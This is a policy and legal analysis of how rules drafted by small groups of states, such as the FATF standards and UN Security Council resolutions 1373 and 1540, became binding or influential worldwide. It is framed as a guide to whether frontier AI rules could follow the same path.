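# Making Small-Group Rules Universal Through the United Nations, and Whether Frontier AI Rules Could Follow

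## What it means to make a small group's rules universal

International rules normally bind only the states that accept them, and a government that dislikes a treaty can decline to ratify it. Yet several rules that now reach nearly every country began with a handful of states. Banks almost everywhere check who their customers are, largely because of standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 group of rich democracies founded the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing as well. Delegates from just 32 jurisdictions came to its October 2005 plenary meeting, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Concludes October Plenary* (2005), while the United Nations has 193 member states. All 193 also have a duty to make funding terrorism a crime, because the fifteen members of the UN Security Council decided so in September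 2001. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Diplomats had negotiated the resolution beforehand, but most of the world's governments had no vote on it.

There is interest in using the same approach for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, and their effects cross borders. Those countries could agree on rules among themselves and then ask the United Nations to extend the rules to every country. Earlier uses of this approach, which are a useful guide to how well it would work for AI, have had mixed results.

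A club is a limited group of states, sometimes with companies or non-governmental organizations, that drafts rules and chooses its own members. A universal body is an organization open to all states, or an organ of such an organization. Universalization is any process by which a club's rules come to apply, in law or in practice, to nearly all states. Rules can apply in practice to a state that never legally accepted them. For example, a small country may rewrite its banking law to match the FATF's standards because it fears losing its links to foreign banks.

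The Security Council fits these categories awkwardly. It is small like a club, with fifteen seats, but it does not pick its own members. The UN's founding treaty names five of them, and the General Assembly, where every UN member sits, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council is a small organ of a universal body and can bind all UN members, so a few governments can both draft a rule and make it universal there.

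### What the UN Charter allows

Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, let the General Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations. Each state has one vote. Except on internal matters such as the budget, Assembly resolutions do not bind states, however large the majority.

The Council has stronger powers. Under Article 25, UN members agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Article 39 lets the Council determine that a threat to the peace exists and then either recommend a response or decide on one. Article 41 covers responses short of armed force, such as cutting trade or communications with a country. Articles 39 and 41 are in Chapter VII of the Charter, so lawyers use the term "Chapter VII decision" for a legally binding decision that the Council makes in response to a threat to the peace.

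Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and Article 27 also requires the agreement of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five can therefore veto it. (In practice an abstention does not count as a veto.)

A Security Council decision binds all UN members, including those that voted against it and those that had no vote. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) settled this in a dispute over South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate there. The judges reasoned that any other reading would strip the Council of its essential powers. Article 25 does not bind states outside the UN, but hardly any remain.

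For most of its history, the Council used this power to respond to particular crises. Even its bolder steps in the 1990s, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and marking out borders, dealt with specific conflicts (Marschik 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislator*). In 2001 it began adopting what scholars call Security Council legislation, meaning Chapter VII decisions that impose general duties on all states and are not limited to one conflict, country or period.

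In *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, the legal scholar Hou classes a resolution as legislative only if it is open-ended about both the states that must act and the people they must act against. In resolution 1267, the Council ordered every state to freeze the Taliban's funds. That order was binding, but it targeted a named group, so it was an ordinary sanction. In resolution 1540, the Council told every state to deny support to any non-state actor seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody knows in advance whom that order will cover, so it works like a statute. Whether the Charter permits the Council to write statutes is contested.

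### Six routes from a club to the world

A Chapter VII decision by the UN Security Council is the fastest route. When the Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, every UN member acquired a duty to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) remarks that such resolutions create law much more quickly than treaties usually do. According to Chesterman's *The Security Council as World Legislator*, the law professor Thomas Franck drew the same contrast at a New York panel that year, noting that negotiators spent twelve years on the Law of the Sea convention while the Council created two criminal tribunals swiftly. The Council is faster because it needs fewer states to agree. Its Chapter VII decisions bind even states that would have declined to sign a treaty, though any of the five permanent members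 can veto a decision before it is adopted.

The UN can also endorse a standard, supporting or urging it without making it legally binding. In July 2005, for example, the Security Council urged all members, in resolution 1617, to implement the FATF's recommendations. In April 2003, the General Assembly took up a text voicing strong support for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market. An endorsement adds no duty, but clubs value it because they can then present their standards as more than their own members' preferences. On the day the Council adopted resolution 2462 on terrorist financing, the FATF put out a statement highlighting the Council's recognition of the FATF's "essential role" in setting global standards.

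A third possibility is incorporation by reference, which gives an outside text legal force by naming it in a binding instrument instead of copying it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) contains a loose version. It requires states to control "related materials", which a footnote defines as items that "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover or that appear on national control lists. The Council did not specify which arrangements. The Council's sanctions on North Korea are a tighter example, since they adopted control lists drawn up by export-control clubs. Incorporation by reference spares the Council from negotiating hundreds of technical entries, but the drafters have to settle in the wording whether later changes to a club's list bind everyone else.

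Clubs can also take a text to a specialized agency. These agencies are separate organizations, each with its own founding treaty and members, linked to the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the standards that make a passport from one country readable at another's border. In the preamble to resolution 1617, the Security Council welcomed ICAO's efforts to keep travel documents away from terrorists. Article 48 also requires UN members to carry out Council decisions both directly and through the agencies they belong to. None of the four main cases below took the agency route, so this report has less evidence about it than about the other routes.

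The traditional route is a treaty open to all states, such as the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism of December 1999. Each government decides for itself whether to consent, and many take a long time. When the September 2001 attacks took place, twelve counter-terrorism conventions and protocols were open to states, but few had joined, according to a summary from the United Nations (2001). Membership rose afterwards, according to the summary because of both the attention that followed the attacks and the Council's call on states to join. There is no good way to separate the two effects.

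Finally, a club can rely on market or aid pressure instead of new law. The FATF publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls, and banks treat a listed country as a risk. In October 2005 it took the Pacific island state of Nauru off its list, as Agence Europe (2005) reported. Nauru had no seat in the FATF, but it had strong reason to care how the FATF judged its laws. Donors and lenders can apply similar pressure by making money conditional on reform. The Kimberley Process uses trade pressure. ReliefWeb (2003) explained at its launch that participants would not be allowed to trade diamonds with non-participants.

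Most successful cases combine routes. In the press release announcing its October 2005 decisions, the FATF also welcomed the Security Council's endorsement of its standards three months earlier. The endorsement gave the standards wider standing, and the FATF's list gave governments a reason to act on them.

### Reading a resolution's verbs

A UN resolution opens with a preamble of reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs that each start with a verb. The verb is the best quick guide to what a paragraph obliges anyone to do. Resolution 1617, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005), uses verbs of several strengths. The Council "decides" that all states shall freeze the assets of Al-Qaida and the Taliban, and "calls on" them to report what they have done, using a checklist. It "urges" them to cancel stolen passports and "strongly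 urges" them to implement the FATF's standards. The words "Acting under Chapter VII" apply to the whole resolution, so those words alone do not turn every paragraph into a command.

| Verb | Example | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Resolution 1373: all states shall freeze terrorists' funds | Binding on all UN members when the Council uses it for a duty on states |
| Demands | Resolution 2728: a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan 2024 | Disputed |
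| Calls upon | Resolution 1373: join the 1999 financing convention | Usually a request, but binding in some contexts |
| Urges, strongly urges | Resolution 1617: implement the FATF's standards | No legal duty; "strongly" adds political weight only |
| Strongly supports, welcomes | Resolution 1459: the Kimberley scheme | Approval, with no duty to do anything |
| Takes note of | Common in General Assembly texts | Neutral |

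The table describes the Council, except for its last row. The Assembly uses many of the same verbs, but it cannot bind states' conduct, so even its strongest wording is a recommendation. The bottom of the scale comes from an Assembly ruling adopted in September 2001. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) treats both phrases as neutral, neither approval nor disapproval, so a club whose rules the Assembly only "takes note of" has not received an endorsement.

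Lawyers disagree about the middle of the scale. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice said that whether a Security Council resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances, rather than on any single word. Applying that test, the Court held that a paragraph that "calls upon all States" to avoid certain dealings with South Africa was binding. It also rejected the argument that only Chapter VII decisions bind.

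Hou applies a stricter test and counts a paragraph as binding only if the Council both invoked Chapter VII and wrote "decides". Hou argues that diplomats who agree that a text should bind have no motive to avoid the clearest available words, so when those words are missing, somebody probably objected.

The argument came up again in March 2024, when the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza without mentioning Chapter VII or using "decides". VOA's *US, China at Odds Over Gaza Cease-Fire Resolution* (2024) reported that the United States, which had abstained, called the resolution nonbinding, while China called it binding. Hannah Birkenkötter's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024), published on Verfassungsblog, argues that it was binding because the Council cannot itself create a ceasefire, so "demands" is the natural word for ordering one. Lea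 Brilmayer of Yale Law School told VOA that nobody could answer the question with complete certainty, because Council members who disagree about a text's force have no shared intention that a lawyer could identify.

The Court's approach has more legal authority because it comes from the UN's principal court, but Hou's rule is safer for drafters. A drafter who wants 193 governments to change their laws, without argument about whether they must, should use the word "decides". Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both use it and also invoke Chapter VII, so their core duties are binding under either approach.

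### Four questions for every case

A rule's verbs determine what a state is formally obliged to do, but they are little guide to whether it will comply. A request backed by a trade ban can influence governments more than a command that nobody enforces. So it helps to ask the same four questions about each case: who drafted the rule, whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what a state loses by ignoring it.

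| Case | Who drafted it | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a state loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001), terrorist financing | Security Council members, partly with wording from a 1999 treaty | All UN members | A committee of all fifteen Council members, from states' own reports | No automatic penalty; it breaches a Charter duty |
| Resolution 1540 (2004), weapons of mass destruction | Security Council members | All UN members | A second committee of all fifteen, also from states' reports | No automatic penalty; it breaches a Charter duty |
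| Kimberley Process (2003), conflict diamonds | African producers, then other governments, industry and civil society | Nobody through the UN; participants commit themselves | The participants | Rough-diamond trade with participants |
| FATF recommendations | FATF members | Nobody through the UN; members commit themselves | Experts from other states, in mutual evaluations | Its standing with foreign banks and investors, if the FATF lists it |

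A mutual evaluation is a structured review in which experts from other member states grade a state's laws and how well they work. The Council's committees began with a much lighter process, asking every government to describe its own progress within 90 days under resolution 1373 and within six months under resolution 1540. The 1540 committee was supposed to last two years at most, but the Council has kept extending it, and its mandate now runs to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

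In the last two columns, the rules with the most legal force have no set penalty, while the two without legal force carry a commercial penalty. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that making a rule binding by vote and getting compliance with it are separate tasks.

The term "club-made" in the first column fits some of these cases better than others. It clearly fits the FATF, where a limited group wrote the standards and outsiders then came under pressure to meet them. The Kimberley Process also involved a limited group, but it was hardly a case of great powers writing rules for weak states. Southern African diamond producers started it in 2000, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Text Strongly Supports "Kimberley Process" Certification Scheme* (2003) records, and they had a legitimate industry to protect from association with rebel diamonds. By the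 time the Security Council gave its support in January 2003, the scheme involved more than 30 governments, the European Community, diamond companies and civil society groups, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for ‘Kimberley Process’* (2003).

Resolution 1373's duty to criminalize the funding of terrorism closely follows the 1999 convention, which states had negotiated in the General Assembly, where all of them could take part. The small group chose which parts of that text would bind every state at once, including the many that had not joined the treaty, and added duties of its own. That history may help explain why states accepted resolution 1373 fairly readily, while resolution 1540, which was not based on a single treaty text, provoked what Marschik calls "much more intense reactions". The mood in the weeks after the September 2001 attacks surely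 explains a good part of the difference too.

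## Resolution 1373: counter-terrorism financing duties imposed on every state

The United States wrote resolution 1373, according to a State Department report from the day of the vote, *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism* (Aita, 2001). American diplomats proposed the text on Wednesday 26 September 2001, and the Council adopted it that Friday night, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Americans circulated the draft among the permanent members first, and Council delegations had little time to consult their capitals, according to an Ottawa doctoral thesis, *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism* (Mirzaei Yengejeh, 2016). Some governments thought the whole General Assembly should have considered such a measure, PBS NewsHour reported in *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001).

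All fifteen Security Council members voted in favour by show of hands, and nobody made a speech. The official record, the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), shows the session running from 9:55 to 10 p.m., so it probably lasted five minutes rather than the three reported in the UN's press release. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, called the resolution unprecedented but noted that it drew heavily on texts the UN had already approved. Much of the wording was indeed old, but no earlier text had made these duties binding on every state.

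### What the Council ordered and what it requested

Paragraphs 1 and 2 open with "decides" and are binding. Paragraph 1 requires states to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts. They must also freeze the assets of people who commit such acts or help with them, and forbid anyone in their territory to supply those people with funds or financial services.

Paragraph 2 goes well beyond finance. States must not give terrorists any support, "active or passive", and must deny them safe haven. They must bring terrorists to justice, with sentences that reflect the seriousness of the crime, and give one another as much help as possible in criminal investigations. They must also control their borders and the issuing of passports well enough to stop terrorists from moving around.

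Paragraph 3 only "calls upon" states to share operational intelligence, cooperate through treaties, join the anti-terrorism conventions and check that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism. Most intelligence sharing is therefore voluntary, although states must give early warning and help other countries' prosecutors.

According to the IMF's *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, part of a handbook on drafting laws against terrorist financing, the difference between the resolution's binding duties and its requests may matter little to the officials who write the legislation. The Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor the whole resolution, including the requests.

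In 2001 the Council only asked states to join the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, but it ordered every state to carry out the convention's central duty. The Council has long been reluctant to order a state into a treaty. *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (Szasz, 2002) points out that even in 1991, when the Council imposed very severe terms on Iraq after the Gulf War, it merely "invited" Iraq to ratify the biological weapons convention.

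### What the drafters took from the 1999 convention

The convention also began with a priority set by a small group. According to the IMF, the foreign ministers of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) named terrorist fund-raising as a priority in May 1998. France proposed a treaty that autumn, and the General Assembly assigned the drafting to a committee and adopted the treaty in December 1999. The negotiators took the provisions on banks from the FATF's recommendations, but mostly as measures that states need only "consider". The General Assembly had therefore already adopted a treaty that drew on the G8's priorities and the FATF's standards before the United States chose the parts it wanted for the resolution.

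| Subject | 1999 convention | Resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| Financing offence | Providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that they will pay for an act that the treaty defines | Nearly the same words, but for "terrorist acts", with no definition |
| Opt-out | A state may exclude any listed treaty that it has not joined | None |
| Cases confined to one country | Mostly excluded | Included |
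| Freezing | Money used or set aside for an offence, and its proceeds; protects third parties acting in good faith | All assets of people who commit, attempt or help with terrorist acts; no such protection |
| Funds for a terrorist, whatever their purpose | No rule | Forbidden |
| Customer checks by banks | Required in general terms | No rule |
| Treatment of suspects | Fair treatment, human rights, access to a diplomat from home | Nothing in the binding paragraphs |
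| Legal help to other states | A state may refuse a request that looks like persecution | No stated ground for refusal |
| Leaving | One year's notice | No exit and no end date |

The definition in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) has two parts. The first is a list of nine earlier treaties on particular crimes, such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. The second is a general test that covers any act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else not taking part in the fighting in an armed conflict, if its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organization to do something. The Security Council copied the wording around this definition into resolution 1373 but omitted the definition itself.

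The Council also dropped the convention's opt-out for treaties a state had not joined. When the Bahamas ratified the convention in 2005, it used this opt-out to exclude five of the nine listed treaties. Mirzaei Yengejeh argues that by removing the clause, the Council bound states to crimes in treaties they had never accepted. That seems to go too far, because the resolution lists no treaties, and leaving governments without any list is the more serious problem.

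The resolution widened the freezing duty from money connected with an offence, as in the treaty, to everything a terrorist owns. It also requires states to ban supplying funds or services to terrorists, a duty with no counterpart in the treaty. If a bank runs an ordinary current account for a known bomber, the banker commits an offence under the treaty only by knowing or intending that the money will pay for an attack. Paragraph 1(d) of the resolution requires the state to forbid the account itself.

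Grodin notes in *Making the World Safe for Democracy* that the resolution mentions human rights only in its non-binding part, in a passage about asylum seekers. Governments kept their human rights duties under other treaties, but Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those treaties when the two conflict. A safeguard left out of a Council decision is therefore harder to recover from elsewhere than one left out of an ordinary treaty.

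### Duties that most states had not accepted

On the night of the vote, four states had ratified the convention: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan, according to the dates in *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. About fifty others had signed or were still considering ratification, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty like this one. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, so it did not yet bind even the four that had ratified it.

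Of the fifteen governments that voted for Resolution 1373, only the United Kingdom had ratified the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention. The United States followed in June 2002, Bangladesh, Ireland and Jamaica in 2005, and China in 2006. Fourteen governments therefore voted to impose on all of the UN's then 189 members a duty that they themselves had not yet accepted by treaty.

Resolution 1373 took effect under Article 25 of the Charter without further signature, parliamentary vote or ratification. A government could still need its parliament to change domestic law, but if the parliament refused, the country would be in breach. Mirzaei Yengejeh thinks this violates the principle that states consent to new rules. Defenders can answer that states consented when they joined the UN, though this depends on whether such general consent covers legislation by the Security Council.

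### "Terrorist acts" with no definition

The resolution's sponsors deliberately left out a definition of terrorism. They wanted to avoid a long and divisive debate, according to Eric Rosand, a State Department official cited by Grodin. The General Assembly had already been arguing over a definition since 1972, according to Rostow's *Before and After* (2002). Several governments wanted to exempt armed struggle against foreign occupation. Rostow, then general counsel of the American mission to the UN, acknowledges that as a result "every country is left to define terrorism for itself".

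The committee did not define terrorism. Its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, told a press conference in October 2001 that this was not its job, the Washington Institute reported. But the committee did widen the freezing duty in November 2002, when it endorsed the view that states must freeze the assets of suspects whom governments identify, as well as those on the Council's own lists. The IMF handbook notes the concern that governments disagree about who is a terrorist and are often unwilling to share the facts behind a suspicion.

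India shows how broadly a state can define terrorism. The article *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* finds that resolution 1373 did much to frame the Indian debate over new anti-terrorism laws. The Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002 let police hold suspects for up to 180 days without charge and let courts use confessions made to senior police officers. Parliament repealed it in 2004 after complaints of abuse, but moved much of its content into an older statute, the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act.

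The preamble of that older act now cites resolution 1373. The act's definition of a terrorist act includes conduct "likely to threaten" India's unity or sovereignty, even if nobody intended the threat, and a 2012 amendment added circulating high-quality counterfeit banknotes. The 1999 convention's general test would not cover a counterfeiter who did not intend to physically harm anyone.

The resolution was only one cause of all this. India had a severe anti-terrorism law in the 1980s and 1990s, and gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001. The resolution gave governments an international duty they could cite in favour of laws they already wanted, and it set no limit on what those laws could cover.

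A state can also define terrorism so narrowly that the definition excludes groups it sympathizes with. The Arab League's 1998 convention, for instance, exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation. Rostow thought the committee could at least draw attention to such conflicts between a state's regional and UN commitments.

The General Assembly had adopted a definition of terrorism for this purpose less than two years earlier, in the financing convention, and the American drafters had the text in front of them. The IMF handbook advises that a state can meet its duty to criminalize financing by implementing the convention, including its definition. The Council could have required states to do that, but it would have risked a fight with governments that disliked the definition, and perhaps lost the unanimous vote. Resolution 1566, which the Council adopted in October 2004, describes terrorist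 acts in terms close to the convention's, but the Council has never ordered states to use that description in their own laws.

### The defence from speed and coverage

Greenstock argued for acting through the Council on the grounds that there was "now, today, a very real threat" to peace. The treaty had received four ratifications in twenty-one months. Money moves across borders in seconds, and someone raising funds for an attack needs only one country with weak laws, so a rule that covers most of the world can still fail to stop them.

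The half of this argument about speed is weaker than it looks. The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, little more than six months after the resolution. By then it had 26 parties, and 22 of them had joined since the attacks, according to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*. By the end of April 2003 it had 80. (The Council's own request to join may have helped.)

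The better argument for the resolution is its coverage. Saudi Arabia ratified the treaty in 2007, Pakistan joined in 2009, Kuwait in 2013 and Lebanon in 2019. Their banks and charities mattered a good deal to efforts to cut off terrorist funds, but under the treaty alone these countries would have had no duty to cut off those funds for six to eighteen years after the resolution was adopted.

Neither argument explains why the duties had to be permanent. The emergency was a good reason to skip consultation in September 2001, but hardly a reason never to hold it afterwards. The Council could have set an expiry date or asked the Assembly to review the duties after two years. Mirzaei Yengejeh considers whether the Council meant the resolution as a stopgap until the treaty came into force, but the text has no such limit.

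The moment may also have been unusual. Rostow, a lawyer on the sponsoring delegation, doubted that the Council could have passed a similar resolution even a few weeks later, once the shock had begun to fade. His role makes that doubt significant for anyone who hopes to reuse the method.

### Foreign fighters: resolutions 2178 and 2396

The Council again imposed duties on every state in 2014. By then, more than 15,000 foreigners from over 80 countries had gone to fight in Syria, according to an American count quoted by Mirzaei Yengejeh, and many had joined the Islamic State. Resolution 2178, adopted unanimously on 24 September, required states to criminalize travelling or trying to travel abroad for terrorism or terrorist training, as well as paying for or organizing such trips. A person can commit these offences before any attack happens, and proving them depends heavily on showing what the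 traveller intended. Like resolution 1373, resolution 2178 did not define terrorism, so each state could apply its own legal definition.

Some of the drafting had improved. The binding part of the text now told states to act consistently with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. Mirzaei Yengejeh also sees a retreat from direct law-making, since the later resolution told states to have adequate criminal offences but left the wording to them. The difference is small, because Resolution 1373 had also left the wording to states when it told them to "ensure" that terrorist acts were serious crimes in domestic law.

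The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2396 on 21 December 2017 to deal with fighters returning home or moving elsewhere as the Islamic State lost its territory. The resolution sets detailed requirements for border control. States must obtain passengers' passport details from airlines before arrival and develop the ability to collect and analyse booking records. They must also build watch lists of known and suspected terrorists and set up systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

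The passport-data rule shows how a request can become a requirement. In 2014 the Council only "called upon" states to require this information from airlines. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, then made it one of its own standards, and in 2017 the Council cited that standard and used the word "decides". The watch lists extend the old gap to new databases, because each government decides who counts as a suspected terrorist and the resolution encourages governments to share their lists.

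### The regime in 2025 and 2026

Resolution 1373 remains in force because it has no end date. The convention now binds almost as many states, with about 190 parties. According to Verdragenbank, Iran joined on 29 October 2025, which the FATF had demanded for years. By then, the Council's duty to criminalize terrorist financing had bound Iran for twenty-four years.

The original reason for the resolution no longer applies to most states, but the resolution and the convention still differ. Governments can withdraw from the convention but not from the resolution, and only the convention defines terrorist acts and includes protections for suspects.

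The Security Council has kept adding to its counter-terrorism code, with little open resistance, but it has been much slower to legislate on new subjects. In November 2016 Mirzaei Yengejeh thought it almost inconceivable that the Council would legislate again, and resolution 2396 followed thirteen months later. Wang, a law scholar in Shanghai, argues more cautiously that the Council has largely refrained from legislative resolutions over the past decade because its members learned from the reaction to resolution 1540. Resolution 2396 is hard to fit into that account unless one treats it as an extension of duties that states had already accepted in 2001, which may be the right reading.

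## Resolution 1540: nonproliferation duties imposed on every state

Three treaties cover weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They mainly regulate what states do and bind only those that have joined. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center think tank, reports that private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly selling weapons technology to governments in the early 2000s. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that supplied foreign nuclear programmes. Western governments intercepted one shipment to Libya that carried parts, made in a Malaysian factory, for the centrifuges used to enrich uranium.

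Governments also feared that terrorists would get such weapons. A British diplomat told the Security Council in April 2004 that Osama bin Laden had called it a "duty" to obtain nuclear weapons (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). This was a different problem from Khan's sales, which were to states, but a country with no law against private dealing in weapons technology is a convenient base for both dealers like Khan and terrorists.

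Pakistan argued that the existing treaties already required most of the necessary laws. It had a point about chemical and biological weapons, because both conventions require their members to ban the prohibited activities by private parties too. The NPT has no such rule, and none of the three treaties bound countries that had not joined. UN talks on a separate treaty against nuclear terrorism had stalled before September 2001. Negotiators finished that treaty in April 2005, after seven years of work and a year after the Council adopted Resolution 1540.

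### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution on 23 September 2003. He wanted every UN member to criminalize proliferation, secure sensitive materials and adopt strict export controls "consistent with international standards". Britain had already circulated a paper in the European Union early that year suggesting a counter-proliferation committee that would draw on the experience of the Counter-Terrorism Committee, according to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), a history of the drafting.

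The five permanent members exchanged drafts from October 2003 until March 2004, sometimes changing the text every three or four days. A draft of 16 December did not invoke Chapter VII. Three days later, the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII" opened two paragraphs, and by January it covered all of them. China agreed last, after the others had dropped a call to "interdict" suspicious shipments.

These talks were formally closed, but Datan writes that other governments, the press and campaign groups were deliberately allowed to follow the early drafts and comment on them, because such a sensitive subject needed wider input. Disarmament groups sent Council members suggested wording and campaigned for a public meeting, which Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland also requested. On 6 April the sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries,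 and on 22 April the Council held an open debate.

All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April. France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored it, according to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

### What states must do

The first three numbered paragraphs of UN *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) contain the main duties, and each opens with a form of "decides". Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

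Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws that ban all of these activities by non-state actors, from developing such weapons or their means of delivery to using them. These laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The prohibition applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", but not only for those purposes, so it also covers a dealer who only wants money.

Paragraph 3 demands the most work. States must control the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", a term that takes in equipment and technology with civilian uses. They must:

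- keep account of such items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, check who the end user is, and control the financing and transport services behind such trade.

South Africa warned that these controls could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. A government that neither has nor wants a weapons programme may still have to write a licensing law and train customs officers to apply it.

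A footnote in the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Datan doubts that this definition would clearly have covered Khan, whose network seems to have been entangled with the Pakistani state. The doubt matters for paragraphs 1 and 2, which apply only to non-state actors, but less for paragraph 3, which requires states to control exports whoever the seller is.

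The footnote also limits "means of delivery" to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the term excludes piloted aircraft.

### What the resolution leaves open

The resolution requires laws, accounting systems, physical protection and border checks to be "appropriate" and "effective", but it sets no technical standards, so each government decides what those words mean. Bush had asked for export controls that matched international standards, but the final text dropped that requirement. The Stimson Center notes that many people have questioned the terms because countries differ over what is appropriate, although model laws have since brought governments closer to a shared understanding.

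The resolution does not name any export-control club or adopt a club's list of controlled goods. The preamble only welcomes the efforts of "multilateral arrangements", and paragraph 6 calls on states to draw up their own lists "when necessary". In the open debate, Pakistan said that the lists of closed groups could not be imposed on countries outside them. South Africa, however, argued that officials need a list to know exactly what to control, and both South Africa and Peru feared that without one, states would interpret the duty in conflicting ways. The vague wording made the resolution easier to accept but left the hardest technical work to national officials.

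States must punish exporters who break the rules, but the resolution contains no penalty for a state that fails to do so. The British delegation said any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. Even the first report to the committee is requested rather than required.

### Objections and concessions

Many speakers on 22 April supported the aim but objected to the method. India, Pakistan, Cuba, Indonesia, Egypt and Mexico all criticized the Council for making general law, though Switzerland and Algeria could accept this as an exception. Several governments also worried that a Chapter VII resolution might later be used as a pretext for force. They had seen the United States and Britain use earlier Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq the year before.

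| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mention disarmament | Non-Aligned Movement, Canada, Germany and others | Two references, both in the preamble |
| Create no duties under treaties that a state has not joined | India, Pakistan | Accepted; the wording refers to treaties to which states "are parties" |
| Exclude past conduct | Pakistan | Accepted; the sponsors added "henceforth" to the preamble |
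| Give the committee two years instead of six months | European Union, Chile and others | Accepted |
| Drop Chapter VII, or limit it to the first three paragraphs | Non-Aligned Movement; Brazil, Algeria and Benin | Refused; sponsors said in the debate that the text did not authorize enforcement |
| List the controlled items | Peru, South Africa | Refused |
| Call for a treaty on the same subject | Algeria | Refused |
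| Admit states from outside the Council to the committee | India | Refused |

Pakistan did well in the negotiations partly because it held an elected seat on the Security Council that year. The sponsors could have passed the resolution without its vote, but they wanted unanimity. After three revisions Pakistan voted in favour, and its ambassador went through the changes one by one. He also said Pakistan would not accept any demand to inspect its nuclear facilities.

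India was not on the Security Council, so it had no vote. It benefited from the wording on treaties, which it had also sought, but remained unhappy with the Council's role. The day before the vote, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) gave the draft general support. It also rejected "externally prescribed norms or standards" that conflicted with India's constitution, interests or sovereignty, a reservation that a government can apply to almost any duty it dislikes.

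The European Union wanted the Council to ask all states, including those that had not joined the weapons treaties, to promote them, but this was one of the points that Pakistan won.

These concessions changed the preamble, the committee and the non-binding paragraphs more than the core duties. Datan reports that the main paragraph on domestic controls changed little after December, when only the permanent members were formally negotiating. The biggest deletion, the removal of the interdiction clause, was a concession to China, which had a veto.

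### A more open process than in 2001

Resolution 1540 took seven months to adopt, whereas Resolution 1373 had gone from an American proposal to a binding decision in about two days, with no speeches at the vote. Thirty-six states from outside the Council asked to speak in the open debate on Resolution 1540, and thirteen of the fifteen Council members explained their votes on 28 April. The British ambassador said that the sponsors had worked, "perhaps uniquely", with the wider UN membership.

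The sponsors had more need to consult this time because the shock of September 2001 had faded and, as Datan points out, resolution 1540 was not based on a negotiated treaty. New Zealand told the Council that the resolution would fail without member states' support. It urged the Council to dispel any impression that a small group was drafting laws in private for everyone else.

But the formal consultation came late. The permanent members kept formal control of the text for about five months, while other states had it for roughly one month. Speakers in the open debate had four minutes each, and the vote followed six days later. In the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt expressed surprise that the sponsors wanted to vote before the end of the month, and Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked the Council not to rush. It is hard to see what would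 have been lost by waiting until the summer.

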